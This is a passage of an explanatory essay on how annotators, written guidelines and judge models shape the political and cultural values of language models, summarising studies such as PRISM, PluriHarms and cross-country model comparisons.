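Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach "completely false". Transperfect said that it had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. As AppleInsider pointed out, neither company denied that the guidelines change regularly. The reported edits may have been an attempt to please the new administration or routine maintenance of a list of subjects that cause trouble. In either case, they changed which subjects 200 people had to treat as contested. Apple also said that it uses outside companies to evaluate its models, so it is unclear whether any of these ratings were used in training.

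Documents like these show that a company had an opportunity to influence its model, and sometimes what it wanted, but not what the model learned. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. FlowingData (2025) reports that xAI's updates up to 11 July 2025 had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right and the answers to about a third to the left. Most of the leftward shifts were on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, where one would expect a campaign against "woke ideology" to have had the most effect.

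The tutors may not have caused Grok's rightward moves. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) attributed its shift to the right that July to xAI's change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Such a change needs no training or ratings. Earlier that year, Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI said a single employee had altered the prompt without approval.

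### From raters to written principles and judge models

In 2022, Anthropic left more to its annotators' judgment than OpenAI did. Its researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, as Coyne recounts, and chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. The researchers did not filter workers for agreement with their own views. Anthropic has since published Claude's constitution, and OpenAI has published its Model Spec. These documents set out much of what a rater might once have decided alone.

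AI feedback can replace human raters entirely. It costs less than human feedback and does about as well on standard tests, sometimes better. The developer can give a judge model, which compares or scores answers, the same kind of manual it would give to people. According to Coyne, the people who write a constitution put their own preferences into it, and the judge then applies their words using what it absorbed from its training text. Someone who writes that Claude should prefer the "fairer" answer therefore leaves part of the decision to the many people whose use of "fair" the model learned from.

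Developers have trusted judge models partly because the models agree with people up to 80% of the time, but researchers found such agreement mainly on tasks where most people give the same answer. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that divide people, such as whether parallel universes exist and whether protection from deportation for people brought to the United States as children is good for the country. When answering the questions themselves, the models could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As judges, they compared two answers of up to 100 words, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and could declare a tie.

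All five models were much less neutral when judging answers than when giving them. On the controversial questions, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points below the share of neutral answers. The gap narrowed to between 46 and 68 points when the models scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 and equal scores counted as neutral. So a model that gives users a neutral answer to a question may still reward one side when it judges answers to that question.

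The judges paid close attention to how well an answer argued its case, so a verdict for one side may reflect better writing rather than a political preference. In a preliminary test with GPT-4o, the researchers replaced the arguments with bare answers such as "yes" and "no". The model then gave both sides very low scores and was extremely neutral, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than the stance. But if a model regularly writes a better case for one side, and its judge rewards good writing, training will still push it towards that side.

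A developer could also get mostly ties or mostly winners from the same arguments, depending on which model judges them. In staged debates between two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie 8 to 11% of the time whichever model did the debating, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 62 to 65% of the time.

Relying on a single judge model can also make the trained model's answers one-sided on a question that closely divides people. Suppose human raters would pick the supportive answer to an immigration question 55% of the time, but a judge model picks it 95% of the time. If the model being trained starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.5, training on the human ratings would lead it to give the supportive answer 60% of the time. Training on the judge's ratings would raise this to 99.7%. Radharapu and colleagues did not train a model on their judges' verdicts, so we don't know how large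 the effect is in practice.

### An audit of the data itself

When a developer releases its preference data, researchers can examine it for values. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, drew up seven categories of human values from philosophy and ethics journals. Five Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani researchers then labelled 6,501 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. The team trained a classifier on these labels and used it to sort the rest of that dataset and two others, one from OpenAI's WebGPT project and one of tasks that GPT-4 had answered.

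Three of the seven categories account for most of the result:

| Category | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT | GPT-4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues concluded that the datasets contain much about information and little about values such as justice. A model that sees few examples about rights may handle such questions badly. But preference training depends on the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, and here the two columns are almost identical. The two conversations in an Anthropic pair are the same until the assistant's last reply. The classifier read only the first 128 tokens, or pieces of text, so in longer conversations it may not have reached that reply.

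The categories mostly describe what people asked about. The "wisdom and knowledge" category, for example, includes a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel. It shows what the person asking wanted to know, but little about the annotator who compared the replies. For WebGPT, the team ran the classifier on only the first answer in each pair, whether or not the annotator had preferred it. The audit therefore measures which subjects came up, but not which side the annotators took.

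The individual choices were more revealing. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the annotator preferred a reply that suggested redefining "woman" and using the word "Wombo" instead. Obi and colleagues consider this answer unethical and say it could harm people if a developer trained a model on it. But the annotator may have chosen it only because the alternative seemed worse.

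The audit also relies on a reference group, its five researchers. They reached high agreement on a test set of 200 conversations (0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but only after several rounds of discussing how to apply the categories. Their agreement shows that they had learned to use a shared scheme, though five people with another scheme might have agreed just as well on different labels.

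### Whether an annotator's values are an error

Suppose an annotator thinks hedging about abortion is cowardly and marks down every balanced answer. Whether she is doing her job badly depends on her role, and Coyne distinguishes three that annotators can have. Under extension, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under evidence, they help the designers find something out, which may be a fact or what a community believes. Under authority, they have some right to decide how the model behaves because they represent the public.

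| Role | Whom to recruit | What the annotator's own values are |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | An error wherever they differ from the designers' |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | An error if they lead her away from the truth |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Part of what the designers want to measure |
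| Authority | A random or representative sample | A legitimate reason to change the model |

How a developer should treat disagreement also depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are meant to apply the developer's own judgment, the developer can correct or remove those who depart from it and treat split votes as noise. If they are meant to show what a community thinks, the developer should keep the percentages, because a 60–40 split is part of the result. If they have the authority to decide, the developer needs a fair rule for settling their disputes, and majority voting is only one option.

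Each role annotators can play also implies a view of neutrality. If they serve as an extension of the alignment team, a neutral answer is whatever that team would call neutral, so the standard is openly relative to the team. Using their labels as evidence assumes there is a fact about which answers are neutral, which relativists deny. Using annotators to represent a community resembles Stray's surveys of the sides in a dispute. Giving them authority to decide doesn't require a correct answer, because people can accept a decision as legitimate while thinking it mistaken.

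Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But that was only one of the four influences they listed, and they also looked for contractors who understood what different groups might find offensive, which fits the category of evidence better. Coyne counts this as a minor inconsistency. He also criticises instructions that only ask annotators to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator given these instructions cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own conscience, and different annotators may choose differently. xAI's reported instructions are clearer, because a tutor told to look for "woke ideology" is plainly there to extend the company's judgement.

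Problems arise when a company treats its annotators as an extension of itself but presents them as independent experts or representatives of the public. It can then blame them for an answer it selected them to approve, which Coyne compares to laundering responsibility. If a developer rejects applicants for disagreeing with its staff, the remaining annotators' agreement is not independent support for its idea of neutrality.

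Coyne recommends giving each part of the work to a suitable kind of annotator. For an answer about immigration, a developer might ask economists to check the figures on wages and its own staff to decide whether the tone suits the product. A representative panel could judge whether the answer treats both sides fairly, and its members would be free to disagree with the staff.

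## Studies in which different people rate the same answers

A representative panel is worth recruiting only if its members judge answers differently from a developer's usual annotators. Researchers can test this by having many people rate the same answers and recording each rater's background. If ratings vary with politics, age or nationality, a developer can change a model's training data by hiring from another group. Otherwise, "annotators' values" may refer to something more personal, or to nothing stable.

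### Beliefs and identity in the early studies

The early studies concerned offensive language. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts and answer questionnaires about their beliefs. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives compared with liberals (−0.44). Racist beliefs were associated with about a third of the variation in ratings and politics with about a fifth (the squares of the correlations), while gender accounted for only about 3%. Black and white raters did not differ significantly on how racist the posts were, though Black raters found them slightly more offensive (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

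Conservatives were more lenient toward some posts but gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English, so a developer who hired more of them would raise some scores and lower others.

These correlations are large partly because they use each person's average over several posts, which reduces the effect of variation in single ratings. In a second study, closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Racist beliefs were still linked to racism ratings, but the link looked weaker, with a regression coefficient of −0.19. That coefficient is not directly comparable with a correlation, and the researchers had cut each questionnaire to a single question.

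DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, applied the same idea to conversations with chatbots. The part that Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* has 990 conversations and about 65,000 toxicity ratings from 160 people. That is about 66 ratings per conversation, enough for researchers to study how people disagree.

### Krippendorff's alpha

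Researchers often summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two raters give the same answer different labels. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the full set, regardless of which answers they belong to, would differ. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

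In this invented example, four people judge whether four answers are fair:

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fair | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Ben | Fair | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Carla | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Dev | Unfair | Unfair | Fair | Fair |

The raters split two against two on each answer, so four of the six pairs of raters disagree, and observed disagreement is 0.667. Of the 16 labels, eight are "fair" and eight are "unfair". Any given label differs from eight of the other 15, so expected disagreement is 0.533. Alpha is 1 − 0.667/0.533, or −0.25.

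The overall alpha does not show why they disagree, because the same ratings can fit different explanations. If Ana and Ben are on the left and Carla and Dev are on the right, alpha within each group is 1, and politics explains all of the disagreement. If Ana and Carla are on the left instead, and Ben and Dev are on the right, alpha within each group is −0.75 and politics explains none of it. Finding out whether groups differ therefore requires comparing agreement within groups with agreement across them.

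Alpha can be very low on moral questions. For *Social Chemistry 101*, an earlier dataset, 100 Americans guessed how many people would agree with everyday rules of conduct. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports an alpha of −0.032 for their answers, roughly what random guessing would give. Eleven models that answered the same question agreed with one another slightly more, with alphas between 0.109 and 0.155 depending on the layout of the prompt. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same label every time, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement.

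### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 models in late 2023. Each participant wrote a prompt, received up to four answers from different models and scored them on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. For some conversations, the researchers asked participants to discuss a subject that divides people in their community. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

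Participants chose their own prompts, so few of them rated the same answer, and the study mostly compares how groups ranked the models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model from Meta was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. But random samples of 100 people also disagreed considerably about which of the top ten models was best, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

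A few prompts were similar enough to allow a better comparison. For example, fourteen participants, half of them religious, asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that people's preferences differed even when the prompts were the same, as in this case.

PRISM's participants also disagreed about neutrality. Some wanted an "anti-woke" model that would argue with them, while others wanted a neutral one. Answers with a phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower than others, and refusals scored lower still. When asked how important it was for a model to align with their values, participants gave an average of 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26, so many were far from the average in both directions. An alignment team that asks annotators to reward neutrality therefore overrides some of their preferences.

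Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. Groups of only men or only white participants tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the American sample, a group of 100 white participants made a slightly better choice for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100, but a worse choice for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite when offered alongside three randomly chosen models.

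### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked people in different countries to choose from the same sets of answers. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to their mother, and picked one of four short answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a model made by Meta, where most of the researchers worked. The team had prompted the same model to write the other three, choosing two that expressed opposite values and one that was balanced.

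Most prompts tested one of two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. For example, a person who mentions a bereavement might want an answer that draws on their faith or one that says healing takes time. The other scale runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores.

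People within every country varied widely, with the centre of the distribution near "balanced". The distributions looked similar across countries, so nationality did little to predict which answers a person would pick. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were not political. The original survey, which does find large national differences, includes questions about God, abortion and national pride.

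The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned. In English, nearly every model scored on the secular side of one scale and the self-expressive side of the other. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

The survey probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so that side often had two answers while the other had one. But only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two value scales, so dropping the default leaves a typical American with five or six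 choices, an average of roughly three per scale. With so few choices, someone picking at random would score a third or less, or two-thirds or more, on a given scale 74% of the time. The models' scores vary much less by chance because they are averaged over all the prompts.

The models' shared lean is harder to explain away. When the researchers put the default answers back in, people's scores also moved towards self-expression, but a substantial minority in every country remained on the other side. Models could be this uniform even if their annotators were not, since in the earlier calculation preference optimization turned a 60% majority among raters into 98.3% of a model's answers.

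When a model's answers are too similar, annotators' choices may also fail to show their values. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. If a religious annotator has to choose among four secular answers, her choice doesn't show what she wanted. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public training dataset.

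### How little demographics predict

Other studies have directly measured how much of the variation in ratings is explained by raters' backgrounds. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, without seeing a model's answers. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects people most often use to harm themselves. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact.

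Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much of the total variation, because most of it is between prompts. But even after setting aside the 27% that goes with prompt features, traits account for only about 3% of the rest, or 9% with interactions. These figures may still be too high. The analysis did not allow for each person having supplied 150 ratings, so its significance tests greatly overstate how much evidence 100 people provide. The 9% figure comes from fitting 24 predictors to those 100 people, which is likely to pick up some chance patterns.

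Liberals in this study tended to rate prompts as less harmful than conservatives did, whereas Sap's liberal raters judged racist posts more harshly. The effect of annotators' politics seems to depend on what they are rating, which makes it difficult to correct a dataset by changing the political mix of its annotators.

Sorensen and colleagues trained a language model to predict a person's ratings and compared its accuracy when given different information about the rater: none, demographics, some of the rater's earlier ratings, or a "value profile". This profile is a short text, such as "high tolerance for offensive language", that another model infers from the earlier ratings. The raters did not write or approve it. The researchers measured how much useful information each description contained by how much it reduced prediction error compared with no information.

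Value profiles contained more information for predicting a person's ratings than demographics did in four of the five datasets that recorded both. In most of these datasets, knowing all of a rater's recorded demographics improved predictions only slightly. In OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions, however, political affiliation was a strong predictor. Profiles also kept more than 70% of the predictive information in raters' earlier ratings on all four of the larger datasets in the study.

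The researchers then sorted raters into a few clusters, each with a single profile, and compared them with the best demographic grouping:

| Dataset | Best demographic grouping | Clusters that did better |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot toxicity) | Country | 2 |
| Hate speech | Religiosity | 4 |
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | Political ideology | 4 |

The profiles never needed more groups than the demographic split had. On OpinionQA, the clusters largely matched ideology, and one consisted almost entirely of conservatives. On DICES, the clusters split every demographic group, mainly separating people who tolerate rude language from people who react strongly to it. Both kinds of people appear in every country and age group in the data.

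The comparison between profiles and demographics was uneven, because only the profiles drew on the person's own ratings of similar material. A profile may also reflect a scoring habit, since someone who gives everything a high toxicity score will be described as sensitive, whatever they believe about offensive speech. Still, the result shows that individual differences are not only random error, because random errors in earlier ratings would not help predict later ones.

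### Ratings that may not be preferences

Some of the variation does look like error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled view to report. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people asked the same survey question months apart may give nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in PRISM and PluriHarms.

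Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of these cases to people having no real preference and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot from whatever they happened to notice. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

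However, only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content, while 18 were greetings, thanks and the like. The greeting scores may also be less irrational than they look, because PRISM's participants saw each answer next to others, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score when the alternatives are better. PluriHarms tests wording more strictly, though it has only seven pairs of similar prompts. Three of the pairs made the same request in different words, and a person's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

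The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to add together two separate results. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children, and counted a rater as inconsistent if her scores within a theme varied a lot compared with random selections of her own scores. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and checked whether the majority scored it above 50. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when all five came from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 (7%) when all five came from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% is the sum of these, removing the inconsistent half would change about 11% of verdicts.

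This measure also probably doesn't identify unreliable people. PluriHarms includes both mild and serious requests on the same themes, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them will have varied scores within a theme, while one who gives every request about child safety 100 will look perfectly consistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. If so, removing the other half would leave a stricter panel rather than cleaner data.

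Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and the other recorded traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by hiring annotators with different traits.

Random error matters less as the number of raters grows, but only if their errors are independent and have no shared bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction, but they have no rating data to support this. Whether or not this happens, if the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, averaging their ratings is about as good as averaging those of nine independent raters.

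### What "annotators' values" refers to

A rating can reflect several things, and they have different consequences for a developer who replaces its annotators:

| Source of the rating | Evidence for it | Effect of replacing the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Group values | Members of a group agree with one another and differ from other groups | The average moves if the mix of groups changes |
| Individual values | A person's earlier ratings predict later ones better than group membership does | A small pool's average moves by luck, a large pool's hardly at all |
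| Task instructions | Ratings change when the instructions change | Little, if the instructions stay the same |
| Noise | People contradict their own earlier ratings | None on average, unless the errors lean one way |

Group values best explain disagreement when the material is political, as with the OpinionQA questions, or touches on beliefs that divide the groups, as with the racist posts. For toxicity and everyday advice, the evidence points more to individual differences. A developer that balances its annotators by age, sex and country may therefore get much the same ratings on these tasks as before.

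Individual differences can still change a model when the pool of annotators is small. If a country is evenly divided over whether an answer on immigration should hedge, and a developer hires forty people at random, there is a 32% chance that 18 or fewer of them will favour hedging and an equal chance that 22 or more will. In the earlier worked example, with β at 0.1, a pool with 18 people in favour produced a model that hedged 12% of the time, and a pool with 22 in favour produced one that hedged 88% of the time. Neither model would represent the country or any group within it, because the difference between them would come from who happened to be hired.

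None of these studies measures the effect of instructions. PRISM gave its participants no standard for a good answer, and PluriHarms told its raters to follow their own values. Annotators who work for a developer usually have a manual, and OpenAI also screened its InstructGPT contractors for agreement with its researchers. Such annotators' ratings probably vary less than the ratings in these studies, and more of their agreement probably comes from the alignment team. Even a shared manual leaves room for interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could rate consistently, and a developer might mistake their different readings of the word for different values.

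A developer could find out which of the four explanations applies to its own data by giving some answers to many annotators, repeating a few of those answers weeks later, and varying the instructions for some annotators. With only one label per comparison, as in most of InstructGPT's training data, the developer can't tell the explanations apart.

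## Comparisons of models built in different countries

Developers in Beijing and San Francisco usually hire different people, so their models should differ if those people's values shape the models' answers. Researchers have looked for such differences by giving models opinion surveys and comparing their answers with those of people in each country. They have also asked models for ordinary descriptions, such as an account of a politician's life, and checked how favourable the descriptions are.

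### A similarity score for survey answers

The best-known survey comparison uses GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center and the World Values Survey had asked people in many countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave the questions to a model made by Anthropic, their employer. For each question, they compared the probability that the model assigned to each answer with the share of people in a country who chose it.

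Their score for one question is

similarity = 1 − √JSD

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the country's. To calculate it, take the average of the two distributions, measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each one from that average, and take the mean of the two results. The square root of the divergence is called the Jensen–Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. A country's overall score is the average over all the questions its people answered.

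One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. If everyone who did not choose the economy chose democracy, the scores are:

| Country | People who chose the economy | JSD | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.206 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.260 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.603 | 0.22 |

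Most Americans chose the answer the model favoured, but the similarity is only 0.55 because the model gave that answer nearly all the probability, while Americans were divided. A model that gave each answer a probability of 50% would score 0.92 with the United States and 0.70 with Russia. The score therefore depends on how concentrated a model's probabilities are as well as on which answer it favours, and preference optimization tends to concentrate them.

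Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Annotators' values could explain this, since most of Anthropic's human feedback came from North Americans, but so could the base model's training text, which was mostly in English. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised that it made little difference to whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

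They then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. Its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes went too far. About 31% of Russians told Pew that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian. But translating the questions into Russian left its answers closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian.

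### Chinese models and Chinese public opinion

GlobalOpinionQA tested a single American model, so it could not show whether models built elsewhere are closer to the opinions of people in other countries. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared how eight models, including three from China, and people in 66 countries and regions answered 144 World Values Survey questions. They asked each model to state the percentage it would give each answer.

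Their score also takes account of the order of the answers. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers in one distribution would have to move along the scale to match the other:

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

Suppose everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement and a model always picks "agree" on a four-point scale. Every answer has to move one of the scale's three steps, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The Jensen–Shannon score would be 0, the same as if the model had always picked "strongly disagree".

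DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to opinion in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from opinion in Egypt and Myanmar (both about 0.79). Averaging the scores that Liu and colleagues report for individual models shows how little the developer's country mattered for closeness to Chinese opinion:

| Models | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese models | 0.813 | 0.847 |
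| Four American models | 0.814 | 0.835 |

When asked in English, the Chinese models were no closer to Chinese opinion than the American models were, and all eight models were closer to German opinion than to Chinese opinion. Asking in Chinese moved both groups towards Chinese opinion, and the Chinese models moved slightly further.

This is evidence against a simple version of the causal claim, in which a company's local annotators shift its model towards the opinions of their country, but it does not rule out a weaker influence. DeepSeek's staff and annotators may not hold typical Chinese opinions, and they may influence the model much less than the English text that developers everywhere use. A Chinese company that fine-tunes on a public collection such as WildChat also trains its model to imitate an American one.

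The effect of translation seems to contradict the earlier result for Russian, but Durmus and colleagues had their model translate the questions, while Liu and colleagues used the survey's official translations and newer models. Answers can also move towards Chinese opinion while remaining closer to American opinion.

A high score does not show that a model learned its opinions from a country. The average of all the countries' answers matched Chilean opinion even better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so Chile's high score may mean only that Chileans hold fairly typical views. For the United States, the model and the average did about equally well. Low scores are also hard to interpret. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites the political scientists Alemán and Woods, who warned that World Values Survey scores may not be comparable outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If Egyptians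 interpret some questions differently from Canadians, part of a model's distance from Egyptian opinion comes from the questionnaire.

People who speak the same language can still hold different opinions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which tests four newer models, therefore treats English-speaking respondents in Great Britain, Kenya and the United States as separate cases.

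### Describing 3,991 people

For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), which *npj Artificial Intelligence* published in January 2026, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically important people. Most were politicians or military figures, but the list also included activists, judges, writers and others. Asking for a description is a more ordinary request than asking an assistant to fill in a survey, which few users do.

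A typical request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden", referring to the American contractor who leaked secret documents about government surveillance. The researchers then showed the same model the description it had written, in a new conversation, attributed it to "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude labelled its own description neutral.

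The researchers repeated this in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported, which gave 68 combinations of model and language. They converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 1. They also had GPT-4 tag each person's political positions based on the English Wikipedia summary, using 61 possible tags such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union. For each combination, the team averaged the scores of everyone with a given tag, which reduced almost 4,000 descriptions to 61 numbers.

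Buyl and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main differences between combinations of model and language. This method finds the line along which the combinations differ most, then the line at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first line accounted for 54.7% of the variance and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Models answering in English, French and Spanish mostly fell towards the progressive end. The second line accounted for 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power.

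These percentages show how the variation is distributed, not how large it is. Even if all the models gave nearly identical descriptions, a single line could account for most of the small differences among them. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter because so many people use the models.

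The tags also overlap. GPT-4 tagged Snowden as a supporter of human rights, as favourable to Russia and as critical of the United States, so a model that describes him warmly scores higher on all three. Such overlap may help explain why the Russian models were relatively favourable both to supporters and to critics of the United States.

Each score also reflects both how a model describes a person and how it rates its own description. If two models wrote the same description of Snowden but one rated it neutral and the other positive, the study would record a difference in attitude towards him. Having one model rate all the descriptions would remove this problem, but the results would then depend on what that model labels neutral.

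### The user's language and the developer's country

The models described people differently depending on the language of the request, in fairly predictable ways. In Chinese, they were more favourable to supporters of the Chinese state and much less favourable to its critics. In Russian, they were more favourable to critics of the West. In English, French and Spanish, they were warmer towards people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment. In Arabic, they tended to favour advocates of free markets.

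Grouping the models by their developers' region gave similar results. Western models favoured people associated with equality and human rights, while Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents. The two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, differed most from the others and were less favourable to people associated with human rights and minorities.

But these regional averages do not hold language constant. Half of the Russian models' results came from requests in Russian, compared with five of the 42 combinations of model and language from American and European developers. Half of the Arab models' results were in Arabic. Some of the difference between regions therefore comes from differences between languages. The number of developers is also small, and two Arab models cannot represent all the models that Arab companies might build, even though they described thousands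 of politicians.

Buyl and colleagues also compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese, so both the country of origin and the language differed. Among the 40 largest differences, the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with a few exceptions. Because these are the most extreme cases, they don't show how the models describe a typical politician.

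Asking models from different countries the same questions in the same languages makes it easier to separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the language used. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested five American models, two Chinese models and one French model in English and Mandarin. They asked 39 questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. The models answered on a four-point scale, which the team converted to a score from −1 to 1. They compared the average score for leaders of democracies with the average for leaders of authoritarian states.

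The table gives the democratic leaders' average minus the authoritarian leaders' average:

| Model | Developer's country | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 0.24 | 0.25 |
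| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, the two Chinese models favoured democratic leaders slightly more than the American models did on average (0.19 against 0.17), but in Mandarin they favoured those leaders less (0.08 against 0.14). Claude and Grok often refused to answer, so their scores are less reliable, but the pattern is the same without them. If Chinese annotators had given the Chinese models a general bias towards authoritarian rulers, it should have appeared in English too.

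Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that English training text contains more pro-democratic discussion and that Mandarin text may contain more material in line with the Chinese state. Translation may also have blurred some differences. Models may simply approve of things more readily in Mandarin. Ministral's average score for authoritarian leaders rose from −0.21 in English to 0.28 in Mandarin, and its average score for democratic leaders also rose, from −0.02 to 0.31.

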